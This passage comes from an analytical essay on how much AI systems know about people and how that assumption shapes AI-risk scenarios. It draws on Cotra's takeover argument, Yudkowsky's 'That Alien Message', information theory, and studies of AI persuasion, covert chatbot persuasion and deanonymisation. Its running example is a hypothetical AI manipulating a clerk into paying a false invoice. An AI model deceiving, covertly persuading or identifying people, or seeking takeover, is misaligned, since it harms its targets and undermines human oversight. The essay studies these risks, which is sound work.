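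Musgrave conjectured that assumptions drift in the opposite direction under criticism, from negligibility to domain to heuristic, and that nobody notices unless they keep the types apart. An author can make both moves in a single dispute, retreating to the modest claim when challenged and returning to the bold one in the conclusion. Sceptics can do this too. Even if "An AI that knows nothing about you cannot manipulate you" is true, it doesn't support "AI cannot manipulate you" without evidence that AIs will remain ignorant.

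### Cotra's declared assumptions

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* shows how to label a heuristic assumption openly. It argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions all hold. Under "racing forward", companies keep trying to build the most powerful AI they can and do not pause before it could defeat humanity. Under "naive safety effort", they make the AI behave well from day to day but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. The third assumption, "HFDT scales far", concerns "human feedback on diverse tasks", in which developers reward a model for doing well at many kinds of work, partly according to human ratings. It assumes that this training keeps working as models get larger and tasks get harder, until the AI can do advanced scientific research by itself.

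Cotra adopted the assumptions about racing and safety "not because I believe they are true", but as a starting point for discussing how to reduce the risk. In her experience, conversations about the chance of a takeover often turned into arguments about whether people would build such powerful systems or respond to warning signs. She set those questions aside to work out what would happen without special precautions, and said that Karnofsky would relax the assumptions in later posts. This is how a heuristic assumption should work, and because she explained it, readers should not take her "more likely than not" as a forecast.

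Her assumption about training is closer to a domain assumption, because her argument covers AIs that companies build the way she assumes. She thought the assumption plausible enough to examine, but didn't defend it.

She also made several smaller simplifications. Her fictional company trains its AI from scratch in one enormous run, keeps it in a laboratory and only later releases it into a world that earlier AI has not greatly changed. She expected slower progress, with companies continually training models that were already in use. She thought that added realism would not change her main conclusions, which amounts to calling the simplifications negligible. Whether they are negligible depends on the model's purpose. They may make little difference to her argument about what training rewards an AI for doing. They matter more for estimating the overall risk because, as she acknowledged, the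 simplified story leaves people less time to develop safer methods or experiment on weaker models.

The knowledge assumption is not one of the three she named. She assumed that training would give the AI a broad understanding of how the world works, and argued that it would probably come to understand its designers' psychology as a result. Relaxing her assumptions about racing and safety would therefore not change what the AI knows about people. A critic who doubts that the AI would have this knowledge has to challenge either her premise about training or the inference she drew from it.

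### How far the assumption can distort an estimate

Suppose a reader forgets that a scenario is conditional and takes the probability of harm given the knowledge, P(H|K), to be the probability of harm, P(H). The size of the mistake has a limit. Harm that occurs without the knowledge can only add to the total, so:

P(H) ≥ P(K) × P(H|K)

As long as P(H) and P(K) are both above zero, dividing both sides by P(H) × P(K) gives:

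P(H|K) ÷ P(H) ≤ 1 ÷ P(K)

The left side is the reader's mistaken figure divided by the correct one. Assuming that the AI has the knowledge can therefore inflate the risk by a factor of at most 1/P(K). The table shows this for a scenario where the chance of harm is 30 per cent if the AI has the knowledge.

| Probability that the AI has the knowledge | Largest possible inflation | Risk a careless reader reports | Lowest possible true risk |
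|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 times | 30% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 30% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 30% | 0.3% |

If P(K) is 0.9, the knowledge assumption hardly matters, because the 30 per cent estimate is probably off by more than the assumption adds to it. At 0.5 the assumption matters, but a risk of 15 per cent would still be alarming. At 0.01 it could account for nearly all of the apparent danger. A critic who thinks the assumption ruins a scenario therefore needs to believe that P(K) is low, which depends on what AI systems know and can learn.

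The inflation is greatest only if the harm can't happen without the knowledge. Suppose that P(K) is 0.01, but that an AI without the knowledge still has a 2 per cent chance of causing the harm. The true risk is then 0.003 + 0.0198, or about 2.3 per cent, and the reader has inflated it by a factor of about 13 instead of 100. Assuming the knowledge can also make the risk look too small. For example, an AI that manages a power station might be more dangerous if it doesn't know how the operators will react to an alarm.

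The limit also gets looser as an author makes more assumptions, because K then has to represent all of them together. Three independent assumptions, each with probability 0.5, can inflate the risk eightfold. Caamaño Alegre reports the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's complaint that some economic models contain so many assumptions that their results may not hold anywhere else. One of her examples has about sixteen. If a scenario had sixteen independent assumptions, each with probability 0.9, a reader who took them all for granted could inflate the risk more than fivefold.

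### The same knowledge in both places

This arithmetic works only if K means the same thing throughout. An author could easily support a high P(K) with evidence that AIs know a lot of psychology and then base P(H|K) on a story about an AI that knows one person intimately.

Suppose an AI has learned everything in the psychology textbooks but has never encountered the clerk it needs to persuade to pay a false invoice. It knows that people tend to comply with requests from someone in authority, but not whose authority this clerk respects, or that she phones her manager about any invoice from a new supplier. Let T mean that an AI knows the textbooks, and C that it also knows enough about the clerk. Suppose that P(T) is 0.95 and P(C) is 0.05, and that an AI has a 0.4 chance of getting the false invoice paid with C and no chance without it.

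Suppose an AI has a 0.95 probability of knowing the textbooks, a 0.05 probability of knowing the clerk, and a 0.4 probability of success if it knows the clerk. The risk is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 per cent. An author who uses the probability for the textbooks instead gets 0.95 × 0.4, or 38 per cent. The author might say that assuming the knowledge can inflate the risk by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 5 per cent, when assuming knowledge of the clerk can inflate it by a factor of up to 20.

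Using T throughout would also give the right answer. Of the AIs that know the textbooks, only 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent, also know the clerk. The success rate among all AIs that know the textbooks, P(H|T), is therefore about 0.021, and multiplying that by 0.95 gives 2 per cent again. A scenario can use either level of knowledge, as long as both probabilities refer to the same one.

The 0.05 might be too low if the AI can get to know the clerk by talking to her. Suppose half of the AIs that know the textbooks could learn enough this way before she became suspicious. P(C) would then rise to 0.475 and the risk to 19 per cent. Textbook knowledge would matter mainly because it helped the AI learn the rest, and the author would have to explain how that learning happens.

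## How an AI could come to know about people

An AI could come to know about people in four ways. Its designers could put the knowledge in by hand, or the AI could infer it from very little data, read what people have recorded, or interact with people and observe how they respond. An author who relies on the knowledge assumption should be able to say which of these gave the AI its knowledge, because each supplies some kinds of knowledge far better than others.

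### Knowledge that designers put in

In the 2015 LessWrong debate, a sceptic argued that engineers would have no reason to give any social knowledge to an AI built for technical work, such as designing a process for making the first nanomachines, searching medical data for ways to slow ageing, or making long-term financial projections.

The reply conceded that a specialised AI could do without knowledge of people, unlike an AI told to look after all of human happiness. The danger was that the specialised AI's makers might give it internet access.

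Both sides pictured social knowledge as a component that engineers add on purpose or an AI acquires later. Some projects did add it on purpose. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, employed people to write out common sense as millions of logical statements. But developers of general-purpose AI now train it on huge amounts of human writing, so the AI learns social knowledge along with everything else. Leaving it out would take extra work, because developers would have to remove novels, arguments and a lot of technical writing, since even a factory safety manual describes what tired workers do.

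The sceptic's argument still holds for systems that learn from narrow data. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and learned nothing about people. But long-term financial projection, one of the sceptic's examples, doesn't fit the argument because it depends on how investors and voters behave.

Designers can also give an AI knowledge of a particular organisation, such as a staff list. The list goes out of date as soon as someone changes jobs, such as the clerk who approves the invoices.

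### Inferring a lot from a little

Another participant in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* complained that people who warn of AI risk expect an AI to become socially skilled and acquire a theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want) after very little contact with humans. The best-known argument that a powerful mind needs very little data is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008).

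In the story, humans have an average IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. Each change carries one bit of information, and the flickering stops after six or seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. Researchers eventually settle on two theories, that the bits are a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or that they are the record of a simple computer program. To test these, they show gifted students only the first 32 of the 256 rows of bits and see how well the students' theories predict the rest. Ten years later a second picture arrives, which fits the five-dimensional theory and rules out the other. By the fifth picture, humans can predict roughly what they will see.

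Millennia later, the pictures show tentacled creatures trying to teach humans the word "rock". The humans conclude that the aliens are not very bright and reason about how such creatures could have evolved. Once they can reply, they study the aliens' psychology, talk them into providing internet access and build nanomachines. The takeover takes three alien days, which is half a billion years for the humans.

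The humans represent an AI, and the aliens represent us. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the time it had seen three frames of a falling apple.

The story gives less support to the idea that an AI could quickly learn about people than to the idea that it could quickly learn physics. The humans learn about motion from three pictures, but they learn about the aliens' minds only after watching them for millennia and then talking to them. They also start with their own science of evolution and psychology. Knowing a planet's physics still leaves a huge variety of minds that could have evolved there.

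### What three frames leave open

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, answered the claim about the apple in 2023. The essay accepts that the first few images would tell an AI a great deal. From two pictures of a slightly rotated apple, the AI might infer that there are solid objects and that it is seeing a flat projection of a three-dimensional space. But the returns diminish quickly, and the 21st frame adds little to the first twenty.

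Constant acceleration also has many possible explanations. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything equally. Newton's explanation, that masses attract one another, requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. A second apple would make this look less likely, since the two would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in the 1790s, but he needed very heavy balls and a delicate balance enclosed to keep out draughts.

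titotal illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, and then revealed that both were computer graphics. Neither contained any real gravity for an AI to discover.

Yudkowsky had claimed only that relativity would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's theory. titotal took him to mean that the AI would rank Newton's theory near the top and think relativity fairly likely, but allowed that there were other readings. If Yudkowsky meant only that relativity would be one of many candidates, he may be right, because a powerful mind could write down Einstein's equations along with countless others. But the AI could not do much with Einstein's equations until it had some reason to prefer them. The objection is therefore strong against a scenario in which an AI acts on what it has inferred from a few frames, but has little force if the AI has plenty of data. titotal did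 not expect any real AI to have so little data.

### How much a bit can tell

Information theory limits how much data can reveal. An observation of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so it can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, 33 yes-or-no answers could single out one person among the 8 billion alive. This works only if each answer roughly halves the number of people remaining and the AI has a register to look them up in. Even then, the 33 bits only identify the clerk and don't include anything about her habits.

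*That Alien Message* states the limit in terms of probability: one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of what remains. Suppose that the answer to a question is "yes" with probability p. A "yes" eliminates the possibilities in which the answer was "no", which have a total probability of 1 − p, and a "no" eliminates p. On average, the answer eliminates:

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p) ≤ ½

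The maximum occurs when p is ½. Asking whether the clerk's name is Philippa could eliminate nearly everyone, but the answer will usually be "no", which eliminates hardly anyone.

Yudkowsky accepted that there was a limit but argued that it was far above anything humans achieve. He pointed out that a supernova's power is also limited, but nobody should rely on a fireproof suit to survive one. A single webcam frame contains millions of bits, many more than the 33 that would identify a person. But most of those bits may be irrelevant to the question, as in titotal's example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on.

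A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes this precise. Let X be the fact that an AI wants to know, Y the data it has, and Z a conclusion it reaches from Y alone. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits that Y reveals about X. The theorem is:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

No amount of thinking can extract information about X that the data do not contain. Suppose the clerk's bank account has a security question about her first pet, and the AI has only her emails about invoices. If nothing in the emails is statistically related to the pet's name, the mutual information I(X;Y) is zero, and even a more intelligent AI could do no better than guess a popular name.

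The inequality limits what any reader can learn from the data, but readers differ in how close they get to that limit. A detective can learn much more from a room than an inattentive constable can. Greater intelligence helps an AI most where the data contain a lot of information that people miss.

### Why an informed reader learns more

A short message can tell a well-informed reader a great deal. Suppose an AI wants to know whether the clerk can approve an invoice by herself, and thinks that she is as likely to have this authority as not. She writes, "I'll run it past Dana." An AI that has read many office emails might know that 40 per cent of clerks without authority would write something like this, compared with 2 per cent of clerks who have it. Bayes' rule for updating a probability multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two figures:

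1 × (0.40 ÷ 0.02) = 20

The odds that she lacks authority are now 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent. An AI that couldn't read English would find the sentence equally likely whether or not she had authority, so its estimate would stay at 50 per cent.

The informed AI's inference is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because its earlier reading counts as data too. It used the sentence to select from what it already knew about clerks. A scenario can therefore reasonably have an AI understand someone from a handful of messages if the AI has already learned a lot about people. If it hasn't, the scenario needs a much better explanation of how the AI understands that person.

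### Knowing the laws of physics is not enough

An AI with internet access can look up general relativity, so titotal planned to cover next what an AI still couldn't deduce in practice. Those limits matter for scenarios in which an AI designs a new substance on its own and gets it right the first time.

The consequences of a known law can be hard to calculate. In chemistry, for example, Schrödinger's equation describes the electrons in a material to a very good approximation. But storing an exact solution on a grid with ten points in each direction takes a separate number for every combination of positions the electrons could occupy. For N electrons in three dimensions, that is 10³ᴺ numbers. The basic unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons, so its solution would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

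Physicists use approximations instead, but the good ones take a lot of computing time. For one accurate method, the time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons. If a calculation takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it takes about two years for 1,000 and 19,000 years for 10,000. In a 2006 comparison, even a refined version of the method was off by 8 per cent for diamond's band gap, a property that determines how a material conducts electricity and absorbs light.

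These figures are a weak basis for saying what an AI will never do, since better approximations may exist. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of many proteins without solving the full equations. But it learned from shapes that laboratories had already measured. An AI may need fewer new experiments in fields where people have already done many.

A clerk's colleagues predict her behavior quite well without trying, even though nobody can calculate her next email from the atoms in her brain. How accurately an AI needs to model her depends on its plan. If it can try a fraud on a hundred clerks, it needs only a rough idea of how clerks behave, but if it has one chance with one clerk, it needs to know much more about her.

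### Reading what people have written

Human records are the most obvious source of knowledge about people. They include novels, court transcripts, forum arguments and customer complaints. Developers train a language model on such text by having it guess each word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. They score the guess using p, the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next:

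loss = −log₂ p

A probability of ½ gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of ⅛ gives a loss of 3 bits. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss.

Suppose the text is a story in which Ann puts an invoice in a drawer and goes to lunch. While she is out, Bob moves it to a cabinet. Ann returns, and the model has to predict the word that follows "Ann looks for the invoice in the". A model that tracks only where the invoice is will assign a higher probability to "cabinet", while one that also tracks what Ann believes will assign a higher probability to "drawer". If the next word is "drawer", the loss is 0.15 bits for a model that gave it a probability of 0.9 and 3.3 bits for one that gave it 0.1. Training therefore favours anything inside the model that helps it distinguish what Ann believes from what is true.

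The same applies to anger, flattery and embarrassment, because they affect what people write next. The model also has to predict text by many kinds of author, so it gets a lower loss if it can anticipate both the con artist's letter and the victim's reply.

Training an AI to predict text encourages it to model the people who wrote the text, but does not guarantee that it will model them well. Psychologists have used stories like the one about Ann since the 1980s, so a language model might have memorised the usual answer. Researchers can check for this by changing the story in ways the model is unlikely to have seen.

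Predicting people is also different from influencing them. Developers who train a model only to predict replies do not reward it for getting a particular reply. But a good predictor has a large part of what a persuader needs, because someone could have it write a thousand versions of a request, predict the clerk's reply to each, and send the most promising one.

Records contain more about people who write a lot, and people do not always describe themselves honestly. A politician may appear in thousands of articles, and the clerk only in a staff directory. If the AI can read the firm's email, it may know the clerk better than it knows the politician, but the author then has to explain how it got access.

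### Would an AI trained on theorems understand people?

A developer might try to keep an AI ignorant of people by training it only on mathematics. In a written conversation in September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how separate mathematical ability is from other abilities. Ngo suggested training an AI to prove theorems, perhaps with one system setting problems and another solving them. He expected that it could far exceed human mathematicians without having any goals in the outside world.

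Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what theorem-proving involves will think it is more separate from other abilities than it is. Humans prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they use to chip handaxes and deal with other humans. He said that someone who understood this would find it more plausible that skill at theorems could generalise to "chipping handaxes and manipulating humans". He compared this to training a system to drive red cars very well, which also gives it most of what it needs to drive blue ones.

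Ngo answered that there was also a bias in the other direction, since people lump abilities together when they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any mind that could see could also hear.

The human case is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Evolution did not select people for proving theorems, so anyone who proves them uses abilities that evolved for something else. This shows that one kind of mind can be good with both theorems and people, but not that a mind built for theorems would also be good with people. Ngo gave a reason to expect AIs to differ from humans. Genes carry so little of what parents know that each child must learn about the world afresh, and he thought this made humans better at unfamiliar tasks. Yudkowsky accepted the point about genes. He also thought that an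 AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising many shallow patterns and searching widely, without understanding mathematics as deeply as humans do.

Yudkowsky expected science to be harder to isolate than mathematics. A scientist forms hypotheses about the real world and often has to plan experiments, which requires predicting the effects of different actions. Ngo thought the need for such predictions varied by task. An AI that analyses a file of results from a particle collider needs to make far fewer of them than one that controls a body. Yudkowsky agreed that studying data collected by others might be less dangerous than active science, but he doubted it would be enough to protect the world from other dangerous AIs.

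Whoever is right about ability, an AI also needs information to know about people. A list of formal theorems contains almost nothing about how clerks respond to authority, and by the data-processing inequality, mathematical talent can't supply the missing information. But if Yudkowsky's comparison with cars holds, the AI might learn about people unusually fast once someone gave it emails to read. The developer would then have to control what it read for as long as it ran, not only during training. We can't settle the matter by looking at the most capable current systems, because their developers train them on human writing as well as mathematics.

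### What people know but have not recorded

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He called this tacit knowledge. For example, a cyclist stays upright by steering toward the side the bike is falling to, less sharply at higher speeds. Most cyclists couldn't state this rule, and reading it would not teach a beginner to ride.

Laboratory work involves a lot of tacit knowledge. Someone following written instructions may learn when to stop stirring but not how the mixture should look. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that tacit knowledge, uncertain data and differences between environments make it hard to measure how much AI improves people's abilities in biology. Tacit knowledge is a reason to be cautious about inferring practical skill from a written test, but it does not show that AI gives little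 help.

An AI can learn some things that people cannot explain. Few people could write down all the rules they use to judge whether a remark is rude, but their conversations contain many examples that a language model can learn from. This tacit knowledge is hardest to acquire when people leave no record of using it, such as knowing how a blocked pipette feels. Cameras and sensors could capture some of that knowledge.

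In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote about a different kind of knowledge, "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by filling space on half-empty ships. Hayek argued that central planners could never collect all such local knowledge, because it is scattered among many people and keeps changing. The clerk's habit of phoning her manager about new suppliers is local knowledge that she could easily describe, but nobody has asked her to.

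People bring local knowledge to an AI, which gives it an advantage over Hayek's planners. An employee who wants help with a reply pastes in the email, and a company may connect an AI to all its files. An author can plausibly give that AI detailed knowledge of the clerk. But a copy of the same AI at another firm lacks this knowledge unless the two can share what they learn. How likely an AI is to know the clerk therefore depends as much on its access as on its intelligence.

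### Learning by asking and trying

An AI can also find out things that nobody has recorded by asking questions, or by trying something and observing the result. How long this takes depends on what it is studying. A participant in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* distinguished physical experiments from software experiments, which an AI can speed up and which are hard to prevent. Another pointed out that even software would slow down an AI that thought a million times faster than a human, because a 10-gigahertz processor would seem to it to run at 10 kilohertz.

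Cells and clerks respond even more slowly. If a clerk answers one email a day, a hundred exchanges take a hundred days, however quickly the AI thinks.

An AI that talks to many people at once can learn about people in general much faster. Suppose 10 per cent of clerks comply with one wording of a request and 12 per cent with another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the AI would need to try each wording on about 3,800 clerks. A popular chatbot might talk to that many within a day, but an AI confined to a laboratory with twelve staff could not. The chatbot would still learn only which wording works better on average, and a particular clerk might be an exception.

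Experiments on people can also expose the AI. If each probing question independently has a 2 per cent chance of making someone suspicious, the chance of asking 50 without arousing suspicion is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. Suspicion protects people only if those who become suspicious can tell someone who is able to act on it.

Some systems remain unpredictable even after much observation. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely lets a forecast run about 20 days longer (ten doublings) before it reaches the same error. Measuring them a million times more precisely lets it run only about 40 days longer.

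Office life may not be chaotic in this exact sense, but the clerk's reply can depend on whether she slept badly or a colleague interrupted her. Small errors about people also accumulate. If an AI predicts each of 50 decisions with 95 per cent accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all 50 right only about 8 per cent of the time. A scenario is hard to believe if its plan depends on predicting all of them correctly.

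The AI has an easier task if it can respond as events unfold. A driver reaches the end of a winding road by steering continually, without predicting every bump. An AI that talks to the clerk every day can change its approach when she hesitates. Unpredictability is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a plan that has to work without further contact.

The table sets out what each source of knowledge can and cannot supply.

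| How the AI learns | Recorded facts and skills | How people think and behave | Particular people, places and organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers build the knowledge in | A narrow field, after a lot of work | Rules that experts can state, but little of what they do by instinct | A staff list or floor plan, until it goes out of date |
| The AI infers it from sparse data | Simple patterns, but often not which explanation is correct | Very little, unless the AI already knows a lot about people | Facts that the data bear on, if the AI knows how to interpret them |
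| The AI reads human records | Most of what people have written down, but not the feel of laboratory work | A great deal, including some rules that people follow without being able to state them | Public figures and anyone whose files it can open, but not a clerk who appears only in a directory |
| The AI interacts and experiments | New results and some tacit skills, as fast as the experiments allow | Which approaches work on average, if it can reach enough people | One person's habits, slowly and at some risk of discovery, but not a long chain of future decisions |

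## What AI systems have learned about people

Researchers can now test what AI systems know about people, instead of arguing about what a future system might know.

### Recorded facts and skills

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 questions that specialists in fields from ancient languages to organic chemistry wrote to be too hard for AI systems. Each question has a definite answer, which makes it easy to mark. When the exam came out in January 2025, the best models got fewer than one question in ten right. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57.2 per cent, according to the score table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

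The models in this table could use tools, so the scores combine what a model learned in training with what it worked out or looked up during the exam. A score also depends on which questions the developer lets the model answer. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an earlier model scored 53 per cent while refusing 9 per cent of the questions. Anthropic's safety restrictions caused those refusals, so they don't show whether the model knew the answers.

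Someone who passes an exam may still be unable to do the job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as product design, architecture, video and data analysis. Each project includes a written brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours. The agent is given the brief and the files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if at least two of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

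In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Some agents failed crudely, handing in corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. An author writing in 2025 about an AI that earned its living as a freelancer was therefore assuming a skill that no system had. By late 2026 the assumption had some support, because one model could do acceptable work on about two projects in five, but the story still has to allow for frequent failure.

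### Forecasting how people will respond

One can test whether an AI knows how people behave by having it predict the results of experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message, others don't, and the difference between their answers is the treatment effect. The researchers had GPT-4, a model from 2023, answer as a representative sample of Americans would, with and without the message. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and human forecasters did no better.

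A high correlation shows that the model generally predicted larger effects for the stronger treatments, but not that it got the sizes right. If every prediction were three times too large, the correlation would be the same. A model's training data may also have included a description of an experiment.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, dealt with both problems. She gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and had them predict the size of each effect without web search. The studies' results came out only after the models' training data ended. Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people in a study differ from one another. Half of GPT-6 Astra's 862 forecasts, which covered 21 papers, were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result. That is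 less than one point on an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15 points.

This sounds better than it is, because many treatments do very little and someone who always guessed zero would often be close. Vivalt therefore compared the average squared error:

| Method of forecasting | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
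| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

The model nearly halved the error compared with always guessing zero. It also gave a range for each forecast, and the ranges contained the true result about as often as they should have. Such ranges would give an AI with a plan some idea of when not to trust its predictions.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, object to the common practice of checking only whether simulated people's answers look like human ones, which researchers may do when they don't know the real effect. They tested this check on data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages, comparing three language models with simple statistical models fitted to the human data. On a 100-point scale, the language models' predictions of individual answers were off by about 25 points, only slightly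 worse than the statistical models' 23. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the statistical models.

The language models did worst at predicting what people would do. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was only 0.11 among real participants but 0.39 among simulated ones, so the models made people seem more consistent than they are. This matters for risk scenarios that depend on people acting, because a clerk can agree that an invoice looks fine and still not pay it.

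Li and Ji used small models that were already old when they published, so their error figures are weak evidence about the best current systems. Their main objection doesn't apply to Vivalt, who compared predicted effects with measured ones. But her forecasts, like theirs, are mostly about group averages, not what a particular clerk will do.

The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on a later version of the GPT-4 study, warned that predicting people's answers is different from understanding people. For many scenarios, prediction is enough, just as Friedman's billiard player didn't need to know mathematics. The difference matters when a plan takes the AI into situations unlike any researchers have tested, because a forecaster that relies on familiar patterns may fail there without warning.

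### Changing people's minds

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI.

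The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI shifted them by a further 4.6 points. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

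The AI was more persuasive partly because it wrote much more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, and limited one version of the AI to human length and speed. The coached debaters still lost to the unrestricted AI by 4.1 points but tied with the restricted one. The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

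These results are weaker evidence that AI understands people than they first appear. The AI's lead over the best humans seems to come largely from producing recorded facts, and some invented ones, faster than anyone can type. But the slowed-down AI still tied with people who had spent years learning to win arguments, so it must have been about as good as they were at choosing what to say.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again, about ten months later for most of them. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

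Everyone in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when an AI has to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

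The single open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is within the margin of error. On a measure that combined three questions, the covert argument had a small but probably real effect of 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation's effect was about ten times as large, at 0.36.

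The tenfold difference has two parts. Many users in the covert group never heard the argument at all, because they rarely discussed anything that gave the chatbot an opening. After five weeks it had raised basic income with only a third of them. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, and by the end the figure was still only 60 per cent. Being in the covert group raised a user's chance of hearing the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by this share gives the effect on the people who heard it:

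0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The missed opportunities account for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of five comes from the message itself, which was a passing remark rather than a sustained argument. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

A company or an AI that cared less about detection could push harder. Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to raise the subject at most once in a relevant conversation, and they didn't specially train it to persuade. Even so, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and they were less willing to keep using it. The experiment also doesn't show what an AI could do by studying one person for weeks and planning around that person's weaknesses, because the chatbot wasn't told to do that.

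The two studies are compatible. Current AI is very persuasive when someone is willing to talk to it, but much less so when it has to create the opportunity to persuade and hide its purpose. A scenario in which an AI argues with a clerk who has asked for its advice can rely on the findings of Hackenburg and colleagues. If the AI shifts a whole country's opinions without anyone noticing, the scenario's author has to explain how it avoids the obstacles that Velez and colleagues found.

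### Finding a particular person

An AI may also need facts about one individual. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify the writer of a set of anonymous posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and gave the summary to an agent with web search.

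The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Two figures describe this performance. Recall is the share of people it found, and precision is the share of its answers that were right:

recall = 226 ÷ 338 ≈ 67%

precision = 226 ÷ (226 + 25) ≈ 90%

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, so the main change is the price. A scenario writer no longer has to explain why an AI would investigate an obscure clerk, since looking up a thousand clerks would cost a few thousand dollars.

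Lermen and colleagues say that users who linked their accounts to their real names were much easier to identify than most. They also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appears to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, though nobody could confirm every match. In a harder test, the researchers used a different method to match accounts belonging to the same person across film forums on Reddit. When they required 99 per cent precision, they found only 2.8 per cent of the matches.

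An AI that works out who is behind a false name can read whatever that person has written under it, perhaps including complaints about a manager. It learns nothing this way about someone who has never posted, or about the unwritten habits of an office.

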